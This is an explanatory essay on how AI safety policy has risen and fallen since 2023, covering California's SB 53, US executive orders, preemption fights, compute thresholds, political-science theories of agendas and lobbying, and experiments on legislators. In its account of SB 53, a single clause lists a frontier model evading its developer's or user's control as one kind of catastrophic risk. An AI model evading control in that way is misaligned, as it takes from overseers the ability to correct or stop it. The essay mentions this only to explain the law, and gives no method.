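# How AI safety policy agendas rise and fall: agenda-setting, lobbying and backlash against regulation

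## The actors, the instruments and the sequence of events since 2023

AI safety policy is the branch of technology policy that deals with severe harm from the most capable AI systems, mainly frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Its proponents worry about models that help people build biological weapons, carry out large cyberattacks, or escape their developers' control. Since 2023, AI safety proposals have several times reached the top of the policy agenda, the set of problems getting serious attention from officials at a given time. Governments then weakened or reversed many of these proposals, and some came back in another form. AI companies in the United States, for example, went from a federal duty to report safety tests (October 2023) to no such duty (January 2025) to a voluntary testing scheme (June 2026).

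Agenda-setting is political scientists' term for the process by which a problem, and one way of describing it, gains or loses official attention. People use "backlash" for two things that mostly push in opposite directions. Backlash against regulation is an organised political reaction that weakens, delays or repeals rules. Public backlash against the AI industry is voters' anger at the companies and their data centres. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) forecast that anger, and Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) reported that it helped to shape key races.

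### What the proposals ask for

California's SB 53 defines the central concern of AI safety policy in precise terms. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety. Under the text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harms such as biased hiring, however many people they affect, and this exclusion explains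 much of the politics.

The proposals differ mainly in how much discretion they leave to the developer. The mildest is a published safety plan. SB 53 requires large developers to post one on their websites and follow it. The plan must cover how they judge whether a model is dangerous and what they do if it is, but the company chooses most of the contents. Incident reporting is stricter because the law sets the deadlines. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert an authority if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

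Testing before release usually means red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws and see what harm it can do. In an audit, an outsider checks the developer's work. SB 53 does not require audits, but developers must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments.

Licensing would require a company to get government permission before it trains or releases a model. It is the most contested item, and the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, expressly states that it creates no such requirement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, asked after the November elections for a related power, government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

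The last item concerns weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its outputs. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can run or modify it. Politicians often call such models "open source", though strictly that term also requires publishing code and enough about the training data to rebuild the model. Users of open weights can remove safeguards, and the developer can't recall downloaded copies. Some safety advocates therefore want limits on publishing the weights of the most dangerous models. Others ask only that companies protect unpublished weights from theft.

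### Who wants what

Safety researchers work in universities, non-profits and AI companies. Most want binding duties on the few developers at the frontier, and some want training to stop. Philanthropists pay for much of the non-profit work. The largest of these funders, Coefficient Giving, was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Advocacy groups also bring bills to legislators. California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an analysis of SB 53, lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sources.

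The frontier developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are divided over regulation. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is a significant backer of Public First, a political funding network that wants stronger safeguards. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are among the largest donors to the opposing network, Leading the Future. Both networks work through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Companies are also divided internally. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Brockman dropped a second $25 million donation after heavy pushback from OpenAI employees. Positions have also changed over time. OpenAI's chief executive,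 Sam Altman, asked Congress for regulation in 2023 but, by Brookings' account, had reversed himself when he testified again in May 2025.

Venture investors and start-ups mostly want a single set of light rules for the whole country. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded one of the largest venture firms, gave Leading the Future $25 million each, according to Stan. Investors and start-ups argue that small companies, unlike large ones, cannot afford lawyers for fifty states, so heavy rules may protect the large firms they target. Some go further and call safety rules regulatory capture, meaning industry influence that shifts policy from serving the public interest to serving the regulated firms. Safety advocates make the same charge about the absence of rules. SB 53 partly addresses the cost argument by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

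Open-source developers also dislike heavy rules, but for a different reason. Once they publish a model's weights, they cannot supervise how others use them, so a law that holds the original developer responsible for misuse could amount to a ban on publishing. This group includes academics, hobbyists and very large companies, so it is hard to tell whose interest an "open-source" argument serves in a given dispute.

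Civil-rights and labour groups prioritise harms that are already happening: discrimination by automated systems, surveillance, fraud and lost jobs. They often want more regulation than the safety researchers do, though of different things. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, objected when Colorado replaced its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination with a weaker one in May 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). One document can address both camps' concerns. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) covers both discrimination in the justice system and biological weapons. But the camps also compete for the limited time that legislatures have for AI.

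Governments have their own aims, chiefly growth, security and staying ahead of China. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 set out more than 90 federal actions, and Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan* lists accelerating innovation as the first of the plan's three pillars. But a government or party can hold several positions. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that a frontier AI bill written by a Republican was "unfixable", and that a Republican-controlled chamber let the bill die.

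### How binding each instrument is

A summit declaration is a statement of shared concerns that governments sign but no court or agency can enforce. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise, usually brokered by a government, that no law enforces. Such promises can still shape later laws. In SB 53, the California legislature noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, found that some did so inadequately, and made the practice compulsory.

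An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can reach private companies only through powers Congress has already granted. Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers report their training plans, security measures and red-team results. Executive orders are vulnerable because the next president can revoke them with a signature. President Trump revoked Biden's on his first day in office, as Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) notes.

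A state law binds companies that do business in the state and can carry fines. Federal law can override it, which is called preemption. Strong preemption removes all state rules on a subject, whether they are weaker or stricter than the federal ones, while "floor preemption" lets stricter state laws survive. Two members of the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Its original text would bar states from putting "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, one of the two members proposed turning that clause into a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Utah's bill would probably be overridden under the original text but could survive under the proposed change.

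The president cannot preempt state law just by announcing it, so Trump's order of December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) works indirectly. It directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, withholds some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, and calls for a draft statute that would override such state laws. The draft was to exempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and the state's own use of AI.

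A federal AI law would bind companies nationwide and outlast the president who signed it. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that Congress had passed no comprehensive one as of 2 December 2026. Congressional procedure favours a bill's opponents, because a bill must pass both chambers and escape a veto, and most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to end debate. Lau and colleagues count 56 Democratic seats in the incoming Senate after the November elections, four short of 60.

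The European Union's AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without needing national laws to carry it out. It covers foreign companies that offer models in the EU, and the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Training computation and the 10^26 line

A law on frontier models has to specify which models it covers, and most drafters have done this by counting arithmetic. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. Training a model takes an enormous number of them. For a standard language model, engineers estimate the total as

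C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The factor of 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct it. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data comes to about 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the line that Biden's order drew.

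That order also covered computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations would take about twelve days at that theoretical maximum, and longer in practice because real clusters run well below it. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the order set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations.

The reasoning behind compute thresholds rests on scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computation. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes the threshold as a "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" way to pick out models for closer attention. A developer can estimate how much computation a model will use before training starts, and very few companies can afford enough to reach the threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that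 capability is already an imperfect proxy for risk, and that computation is one step further removed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, therefore treat the threshold as an initial filter.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25, and a model above it counts as potentially posing "systemic risk". SB 53 kept 10^26 but includes computation spent on later fine-tuning, which closes an obvious loophole. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated, because cheaper chips bring more companies over it and better methods let developers build dangerous models below it. California therefore requires a yearly review of its definitions, starting by January 2027. Trump's order of June 2026 drops the computation threshold and has the National Security Agency decide which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. This measures the danger more directly,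 but outsiders cannot check the result.

### The sequence of events

Fifteen events mark the main rises and reversals.

| Date | Event | Instrument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 March 2023 | Open letter asks for a six-month pause in training the largest models | Open letter |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make safety promises at the White House | Voluntary commitment |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden orders reporting on models above 10^26 operations | Executive order |
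| 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU sign a declaration at Bletchley Park, England | Summit declaration |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise safety frameworks at the Seoul summit | Voluntary commitment |
| 1 August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force | EU regulation |
| 29 September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | State bill |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | Executive order |
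| 11 February 2025 | The US and UK decline to sign the Paris summit's statement | Summit declaration |
| 1 July 2025 | Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year freeze on state AI laws | Federal bill |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | State law |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump orders legal challenges to state AI laws | Executive order |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump sets up voluntary government testing of frontier models | Executive order |
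| 23 July 2026 | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act | Federal bill |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win both chambers of Congress | Election |

### Why causes are hard to establish

Much of the influence that matters is private. In May 2026 Trump postponed the executive order on AI testing hours before he was due to sign it. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that one draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before launch and that some companies wanted closer to 14. The signed order allows up to 30. This doesn't establish that the companies won a concession, because the White House never released the earlier draft, as CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* points out, and the two periods measure different things. The draft's 90 days ran up to public release, while the final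 30 run up to the model's release to other "trusted partners". Trump said he postponed the order because the draft might slow the United States in its race with China. The public record doesn't show how much weight he gave to that concern or to the companies' wishes.

Several causes also tend to occur at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. The same order followed both Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model the company described as unusually good at exploiting security flaws, and growing confidence among federal agencies that they could test models themselves, according to a former official who spoke to CyberScoop for *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. In the November elections, an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues found that "AI and data centers" weighed heavily on the choices of more than half of voters, but it doesn't show how many were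 thinking of frontier models and how many of data center construction near their homes.

A few governments have made a few dozen decisions, and these aren't independent. Drafters copied the 10^26 compute threshold from Biden's order into SB 53, the Utah bill and the FRONTIER Act. Both sides also learn from each reversal before the next attempt, so a later success may owe a lot to an earlier defeat. Proposals dropped before anyone writes a bill leave almost no record, which skews any count of what works.

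Researchers have had to use several methods to study the question. Experiments on legislators and the public can isolate the effect of a single argument, though in artificial conditions. Coded documents, interviews and surveys of policymakers record which ideas officials took up and whom they say they listened to. Case studies use process tracing, which tests a causal claim against the dated sequence of decisions and documents. Lobbying disclosures and campaign filings show who paid and how much, and votes and polls show what the public did and thought, but researchers mostly have to infer motives.

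## Theories of policy agendas and what they predict

Political scientists and economists developed the main theories of agendas and lobbying by studying highways, smog, nuclear power, trucking and hostile takeovers. The theories are useful here partly because they disagree about whether interest in AI risk will fade on its own or only if someone works to suppress it, and about whether the big developers will ask for rules or fight them. Events since 2023 can count for or against each theory, provided it is clear beforehand what the theory rules out.

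### How a problem reaches the agenda

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked why policymakers take up an idea when they do. He had conducted 247 interviews in the late 1970s with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers in federal health and transport policy. He concluded that three streams of activity run side by side, mostly independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem because a statistic worsens, a disaster happens or complaints about an existing programme pile up. In the policy stream, specialists draft and redraft proposals, often for years, and drop those that look unworkable or too expensive. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of personnel and shifts in the national mood.

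A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. Some windows open on a schedule, as when a new president takes office, and others open without warning. Even then, someone has to connect these three streams, and Kingdon called that someone a policy entrepreneur, a person or group that invests time, money or reputation in promoting a proposal. Entrepreneurs often have the proposal first and wait for a problem to attach it to. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) traces this account to the "garbage can" model of 1972, which describes organisations with unclear preferences, little time and changing participants.

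If Kingdon is right, AI safety proposals should advance when all three streams are ready and stall when one is missing. New rules should also resemble ideas specialists had already developed, since nobody has time to design a solution from scratch before attention moves on. SB 53 gives this second prediction some support, because it took its safety plans from the companies' own practice and its 10^26 threshold from Biden's executive order. A major AI law that passed with no recognised problem behind it and nobody promoting it would count against the theory, as would a series of open policy windows that produced nothing even though proposals and promoters were ready.

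Kingdon's theory is easy to fit to past events, because once a bill has passed, a researcher can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a political mood that coincided. DeLeo and colleagues counted 334 articles that applied the framework between 2014 and 2022, and they acknowledge the complaint that many applications lack rigour. They quote an earlier review which found that scholars using the framework share its vocabulary but define the terms differently. A fair test on AI would have to define a "ready" stream in advance and include bills that failed.

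The original theory also covers only how issues reach the agenda. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats adoption as a further step, in which a government formally selects one idea over its competitors. California's SB 1047 drew wide attention, but the governor vetoed it.

Thomas Birkland looked more closely at one way that policy windows open, the focusing event, which is a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem. In *After Disaster* (1997) he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His definition is stricter: the event must be rare, must do harm or suggest that worse harm is possible, must affect a particular place or community, and must become known to officials and the public at about the same time. The timing matters because officials and industry then have no head start in shaping the story.

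Birkland found that an event has little effect unless an organised group is ready to use it. Congress had argued over oil pollution legislation for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989. Environmental groups pressed for a law, and Congress passed one seventeen months after the spill. Hurricanes did far more damage but had less effect on the agenda, because few groups campaign for hurricane policy between storms.

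AI fits Birkland's theory awkwardly. The announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model, which preceded the June 2026 executive order, did no harm by itself and counts as a focusing event only as a warning of greater harm to come. Anthropic also chose the timing and wording, which makes it look more like one of Kingdon's entrepreneurs than a shipowner responding to an oil spill. Birkland's work implies that a serious accident would move AI up the agenda much faster than a demonstration does, and that slow, scattered harms such as biased hiring would never produce the same jump. If an AI disaster killed many people in one place, with safety groups already organised, and no extra hearings or bills followed, that would be strong evidence against his theory.

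### How attention ends

Downs (1972) argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* that public alarm about most domestic "crises" follows a cycle of rising interest and then boredom, rather than tracking real conditions. He was writing about the environment soon after the first Earth Day and wanted to know how long the enthusiasm would last.

Downs describes five stages. In the first, experts worry about a bad condition but the public does not. Dramatic events then alarm the public, who also become euphorically confident that government can solve the problem quickly. In the third stage, people realise that a solution would cost a lot and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit many of them. For example, cars cause smog, but millions of people like their cars. Interest then declines as some people become discouraged, others avoid thinking about the problem because it is unpleasant,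 and others get bored. By then, a newer problem is usually emerging. In the last stage, the problem receives less attention, with occasional revivals of interest. The agencies and programmes created during the period of enthusiasm almost always survive, so the problem gets more attention on average than it did before the public noticed it.

Problems are likely to go through Downs's issue-attention cycle if most people do not suffer from them directly, if they arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and if they have stopped being exciting. Catastrophic AI risk clearly meets the first two criteria, since almost nobody has yet suffered the harms in SB 53's definition and many people use or invest in AI products. The third is doubtful, because every few months a developer releases a more capable model, which renews the excitement.

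Downs would therefore expect concern about AI safety to fade once the costs of acting on it became clear, even if no one campaigned against it. A steady fall in press coverage and public concern before any organised opposition appeared would support his theory. His theory less easily explains why the issue has returned repeatedly since 2023, although he allowed for revivals.

Downs did not quantify his idea, but Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested it in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, using 2,071 cases in which the United States government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation between March 1933 and July 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Activity was most concentrated in environmental policy, where 67 per cent of it fell in the 1970s. After a peak, governments mostly reworked existing organisations. In commerce, for example, replacements rose from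 38 per cent of changes in the 1930s to 76 per cent in the 1940s.

They also report that activity in five areas stayed well above its earlier level after the peak, by 66 per cent on average. This figure is less reliable than the others. Their own table puts the peak for education, one of the five, in the 1970s, the last period in the data, so there is no later period to measure. Housing activity peaked in the 1940s and was no higher afterwards than before the peak. Reorganising an agency is also only a rough sign of attention, since a government can move an office without changing the office's work.

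*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) describes a different cycle for new technologies, from printing to chatbots, in which people marvel, then fear, then legislate. Dickinson opposes most technology-specific law. In Downs's cycle the alarm passes with the problem largely unsolved, whereas Dickinson worries that a badly designed law will remain after the alarm has passed. AI safety offers examples that fit each account, since Trump revoked Biden's order within fifteen months, but California kept a threshold that came from that order.

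### Long stability and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones start from the premise that Congress and the president can deal with only a few subjects at once. Everything else goes to subsystems, small communities of officials, legislators, lobbyists and specialists that each handle one subject out of the public eye. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) describe a subsystem controlled by a single interest as a "policy monopoly". It rests on an institution that makes the decisions and on a policy image, a simple picture, part fact and part emotion, that makes the arrangement look right.

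While the image holds, the monopoly absorbs pressure, much as a thermostat counteracts changes in temperature, and policy changes in small steps. When the image changes, outsiders who had stayed away feel entitled to intervene. Their intervention draws in more outsiders, so a modest disturbance can become a very large change. New institutions then keep the result in place after the excitement fades.

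Nuclear power is their best-known case. In 1955 Americans expected it to provide electricity "too cheap to meter", but twenty years later they were just as sure that it was dangerous (Baumgartner and Jones 1991, *The Politics of Disequilibrium*). The Atomic Energy Commission, the subsystem's central agency, controlled nuclear policy from 1947 to 1974, according to *Cultural Change and Policy Images in Policy Subsystems*. Crime policy shows the feedback more clearly. In the late 1960s press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings on crime all rose together, and federal spending on it doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues concede that nobody can say whether the coverage, the worry or the hearings came first.

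In this theory, advocates can try to change how an issue is framed or which institution handles it. An issue frame is a way of describing a problem that implies who should act and how, such as "catastrophic risk" or "race with China". Venue shopping means moving a dispute to the institution most likely to give the wanted result. In the United States, for example, a campaign that fails in Congress can try a state legislature or a court. Baumgartner and Jones (1991) write in *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems* that a change of venue "can lead to dramatic reversals in policy outcomes". Some scholars also write of "subsystem shopping", where advocates choose among communities of specialists.

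For AI safety, the theory predicts that the dominant frame should shift before policy does, that groups that lose in one venue should turn to another, and that most policy changes should be trivial while a few are enormous. A major reversal without a change in frame, participants or venue would be hard to reconcile with the theory. A more basic problem is that frontier AI had no long-established policy monopoly to break in 2022, and reversals since then have come so close together that the stable periods are hard to identify. The theory may describe a later stage, once some agency or law is established.

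### Who joins the fight, and who can afford to

Baumgartner and Jones took part of their argument from E. E. Schattschneider's *The Semisovereign People* (1960). Schattschneider compared politics to a street fight in which the bystanders decide the result. The winning side wants to keep the fight private, while the losing side wants to draw in the crowd because only new participants can change the balance.

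*Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff, 2022) found that experts largely drove the early US AI policy agenda and that the public did little to direct it. Schattschneider's theory implies that safety advocates who lose in committee will turn to open letters, the press and voters, while companies will prefer technical working groups. By the same reasoning, the technology investors who put money into the super PACs of 2026 may have stopped trusting that they could win quietly. The theory would be wrong if the side with the upper hand regularly tried to widen the conflict. Widening also has a drawback, because new participants bring their own concerns, and a voter who joins out of anger at a local data centre may not care about biological weapons at all.

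Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why large groups often fail to organise for a benefit that every member would receive whether or not they helped to win it. Suppose that a safety rule is worth $10 to each of 100 million people and would cost five companies $100 million each. The public would gain $1 billion and the companies would lose half that. But few people would spend a weekend campaigning for a $10 benefit they would get anyway if others did the work, while each company would hire a lobbyist to avoid its loss. Small groups with concentrated interests are therefore more likely to organise than large groups with diffuse ones.

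Reducing catastrophic risk is close to the extreme case of a large group's shared interest, because it would benefit everyone, including people not yet born. Olson allowed that a large group can still get its benefit if one member cares enough, and is rich enough, to pay for it alone. Philanthropists such as Coefficient Giving play roughly that role in AI safety. Olson's theory then implies that safety advocates' influence should depend on their funding rather than on how many people share their worry. Repeated victories by unfunded members of the public over well-organised companies would contradict it.

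### Whether companies want the rules

The economist George Stigler went further in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He proposed that companies demand regulation, whereas the usual view was that governments impose it on them to protect the public. Companies want it, he argued, because the state can do things for them that they cannot do themselves, such as keeping out competitors. He concluded, in a line Dickinson quotes, that regulation is "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Dickinson applies this to technology law and expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

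Applied strictly, Stigler's theory predicts that the largest AI developers will ask for licences, audits and other duties that a start-up can't afford. The strict version matters because both camps in the AI debate allege capture, and an allegation that fits a law's passage and its defeat equally well can't be tested. SB 53 fits the strict version poorly, because its heaviest duties fall on incumbents rather than newcomers. A licensing law drafted with the leading developers' help and imposed on companies of every size would fit far better.

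Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" (1983) explains how such a law could pass in a democracy. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the same ban because it closed their competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians an argument they could repeat in public, and the bootleggers had a commercial reason to care about the details.

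Critics of AI safety often cast safety researchers as the Baptists, developers of closed models as the bootleggers, and open-weight developers as the shops that must close. The analogy predicts that rules succeed when a moral cause and a commercial interest favour the same policy, and that the final text will favour the commercial interest wherever the two differ. Endorsements alone can't establish this, because Anthropic might back Public First out of conviction, for advantage over rivals, or both. Its position on clauses that cost it money and give it no competitive advantage would be better evidence. If companies in the coalition consistently support those clauses too, the bootlegger part of the analogy is wrong.

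In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper argues that business has more influence over policy when voters pay little attention to the issue. He compared the politics of corporate takeovers, a technical subject that few voters follow, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted. Politicians had little to gain from learning the subject, so they relied on companies' expertise and often left the drafting to working groups in which business was strong. When an issue becomes prominent, as executive pay sometimes does, these advantages shrink because politicians fear voters more than they need companies' expertise.

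If Culpepper is right, industry should do best in the parts of AI policy that get little attention, such as technical standards and revisions to draft orders, and worst in votes that make the news. Any test of this has to compare similar proposals, since the disputes that attract attention may be the ones in which companies asked for too much. The managers Culpepper studied also wanted much the same thing, whereas AI developers disagree among themselves. When they do, a study has to specify which companies won. If AI companies did just as well in widely covered disputes as in obscure ones, that would count against his theory.

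In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff noted that lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is puzzling if the purpose of lobbying is to persuade. They argue that legislators care about more subjects than they have the staff or hours to work on. A lobbyist provides research, draft text and vote counts, which make it easier for a sympathetic legislator to work on one subject instead of another. This kind of lobbying changes how hard legislators work on a bill without changing their opinions.

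The advocacy groups behind SB 53 appear to supply such help. If the theory holds, meeting records should show both camps meeting mostly with legislators who already agree with them, and more lobbying should produce more bills, amendments and hearings without converting opponents. Evidence that lobbyists spent most of their effort on opponents and changed their votes would count against the theory. The theory also implies that a correlation between meetings and votes doesn't prove influence, because a legislator who meets a company often and votes its way may have agreed with it all along.

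### A worked contest

We can use Olson's argument to predict who will spend, but not how much. In 1980, the economist Gordon Tullock provided a simple way to calculate the amount by treating a political fight as a lottery in which each side buys its own tickets. The numbers here are made up for illustration.

Side 1 values winning at V1 and spends x1. Side 2 values winning at V2 and spends x2. Side 1's chance of winning is its share of the total spending:

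p1 = x1 / (x1 + x2)

Each side chooses its spending to maximise its expected gain minus its costs. Side 1 therefore maximises V1 × x1/(x1 + x2) − x1, and it stops where one more dollar of spending brings exactly one more dollar of expected gain:

V1 × x2 / (x1 + x2)² = 1

The matching condition for side 2 is V2 × x1 / (x1 + x2)² = 1. Dividing one by the other gives x1/x2 = V1/V2, so each side spends in proportion to what it has at stake. Substituting back gives the equilibrium, the pair of choices from which neither side would want to move:

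x1 = V1²V2 / (V1 + V2)²

x2 = V1V2² / (V1 + V2)²

Suppose side 1 is an industry that would gain $90 million from defeating a bill. The industry's opponents first value the bill at $10 million, then find a donor whose support raises that value to $60 million.

| $ million, except chances | Weak opponent | Funded opponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values (V1, V2) | 90, 10 | 90, 60 |
| Industry spends | 8.1 | 21.6 |
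| Opponents spend | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| Total spending | 9 | 36 |
| Industry's chance of winning | 90% | 60% |
| Industry's expected gain after costs | 72.9 | 32.4 |

Total spending rises fourfold, although the industry has no more at stake than before. The opponents increase their spending sixteenfold, from 0.9 to 14.4, which gives the industry a reason to spend more too. When the opponents spent 0.9, doubling the industry's budget would have cost another 8.1 and added less than five percentage points to its chance of winning, a gain worth about 4.3. Once they spend 14.4, a budget of 8.1 gives the industry a 36 per cent chance. Spending another 13.5 raises that to 60 per cent, a gain worth 21.6.

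Total spending in equilibrium is V1V2/(V1 + V2), which never exceeds the smaller of the two values. If the industry's stake quadrupled to 360 while its opponents' stayed at 10, total spending would rise only from 9 to about 9.7. Total spending is high only when both sides have a lot at stake. Heavy industry spending is therefore weak evidence of industry control, because in the example the industry spends least when it is nearly sure to win.

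The model leaves out most of what the other theories are about. It has no legislators with opinions and no public whose attention the spending might attract. A dollar buys the same influence for either side, though a company may have expertise and access that a campaign group can't buy. One side wins everything, while real bills get amended. The model also treats each side as one person with one budget, but Olson's 100 million beneficiaries would not behave like one person with $1 billion at stake, and five companies may free-ride on each other too. It gives no advantage to the side defending existing law, which is a large omission in the case of Congress.

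### Where the theories conflict

| Question | One answer | The rival answer | Evidence that would help to decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does attention to AI safety fade by itself, or do opponents push it down? | It fades as people see the costs and get bored (Downs). | Opponents push it down by changing the frame or the venue, or by keeping the dispute private (Baumgartner and Jones; Schattschneider). | Whether coverage and concern fell before or after organised opposition began |
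| Does industry win more when the public is not watching? | Yes, because politicians then depend on its expertise (Culpepper). | Not necessarily: the better-organised side has an advantage at any level of attention (Olson). | Results for similar proposals in obscure and in prominent settings |
| Do incumbent developers seek rules or resist them? | They seek rules that keep out rivals (Stigler), often alongside sincere campaigners (Yandle). | They resist rules whose costs fall mainly on them (Olson). | Which clauses each company supported, and whether those clauses hurt its rivals more than itself |
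| Does more industry spending mean more industry influence? | Yes, if the opponents' spending stays the same (Tullock). | No, if the industry is responding to a stronger opponent (also Tullock). | Both sides' spending over time, set against results |

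## Experiments on legislators and the public

Random assignment avoids the problem that legislators may already agree with the lobbyists they meet. If researchers randomly choose which offices get which message, the groups should be alike on average in everything else, including prior sympathy. Any later difference between the groups then comes from the message or from chance, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large a difference chance would plausibly produce. Few such experiments deal with AI policy, and the main one on legislators took place a year before ChatGPT appeared.

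### Emails to state legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested whether stories or facts do more to interest legislators in AI. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 U.S. state legislative offices. Some emails contained a narrative, others contained expert information with fact sheets, and the control emails gave only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each email also presented AI as either a matter of economic and geopolitical competition or a social and ethical issue, making six versions. One narrative described growing competition between the United States and China, and another described the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

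Every email invited the office to a webinar for legislators in December 2021. The researchers counted clicks on the links, webinar registrations and attendance. Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the control emails, and narratives raised it by 34 per cent. In an article for general readers, Schiff and Schiff give the figure for narratives as 30 per cent. They conclude only that narratives did as well as expert information.

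These are relative rises, so their importance depends on how many control offices engaged, which neither the paper's abstract nor the article reports. If the researchers divided the offices equally, about 2,400 received each kind of content. If 2 per cent of the control offices engaged, a 34 per cent rise would mean about 16 more offices. If 20 per cent engaged, it would mean about 160 more. Only the larger increase would be a real opportunity for a small think tank.

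Legislators engaged equally with the ethical and economic frames, whichever party they belonged to. So in 2021 a group that wanted to talk about wrongful arrests seems to have got as much attention as one that talked about competition with China, though the study could have missed a small difference. More importantly for AI safety, the experiment didn't test the catastrophic-risk frame, which has caused most of the trouble since 2023. Attitudes may also have hardened. In later research on state legislatures, Schiff observes that early AI policymaking looked bipartisan and asks whether that will last.

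Well-staffed legislatures engaged much more than those that meet for a month or so each year. Schiff and Schiff see this as a dilemma, since the legislatures with the least access to information are the hardest to reach by email. Legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws were also more responsive.

A click shows attention, which is what a study of agenda-setting needs, but it is weak evidence of how a legislator will vote. Clicking takes a second, a junior staff member may have done it, and opponents of regulation have good reason to read what the other side sends. Even a written reply may be weak evidence of support. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes an experiment in which researchers sent state legislators letters written by people and letters written by GPT-3, an early language model. On gun control and health policy, the two kinds drew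 almost identical response rates. Offices answer mail routinely, and a reply doesn't show whether anyone there changed their mind.

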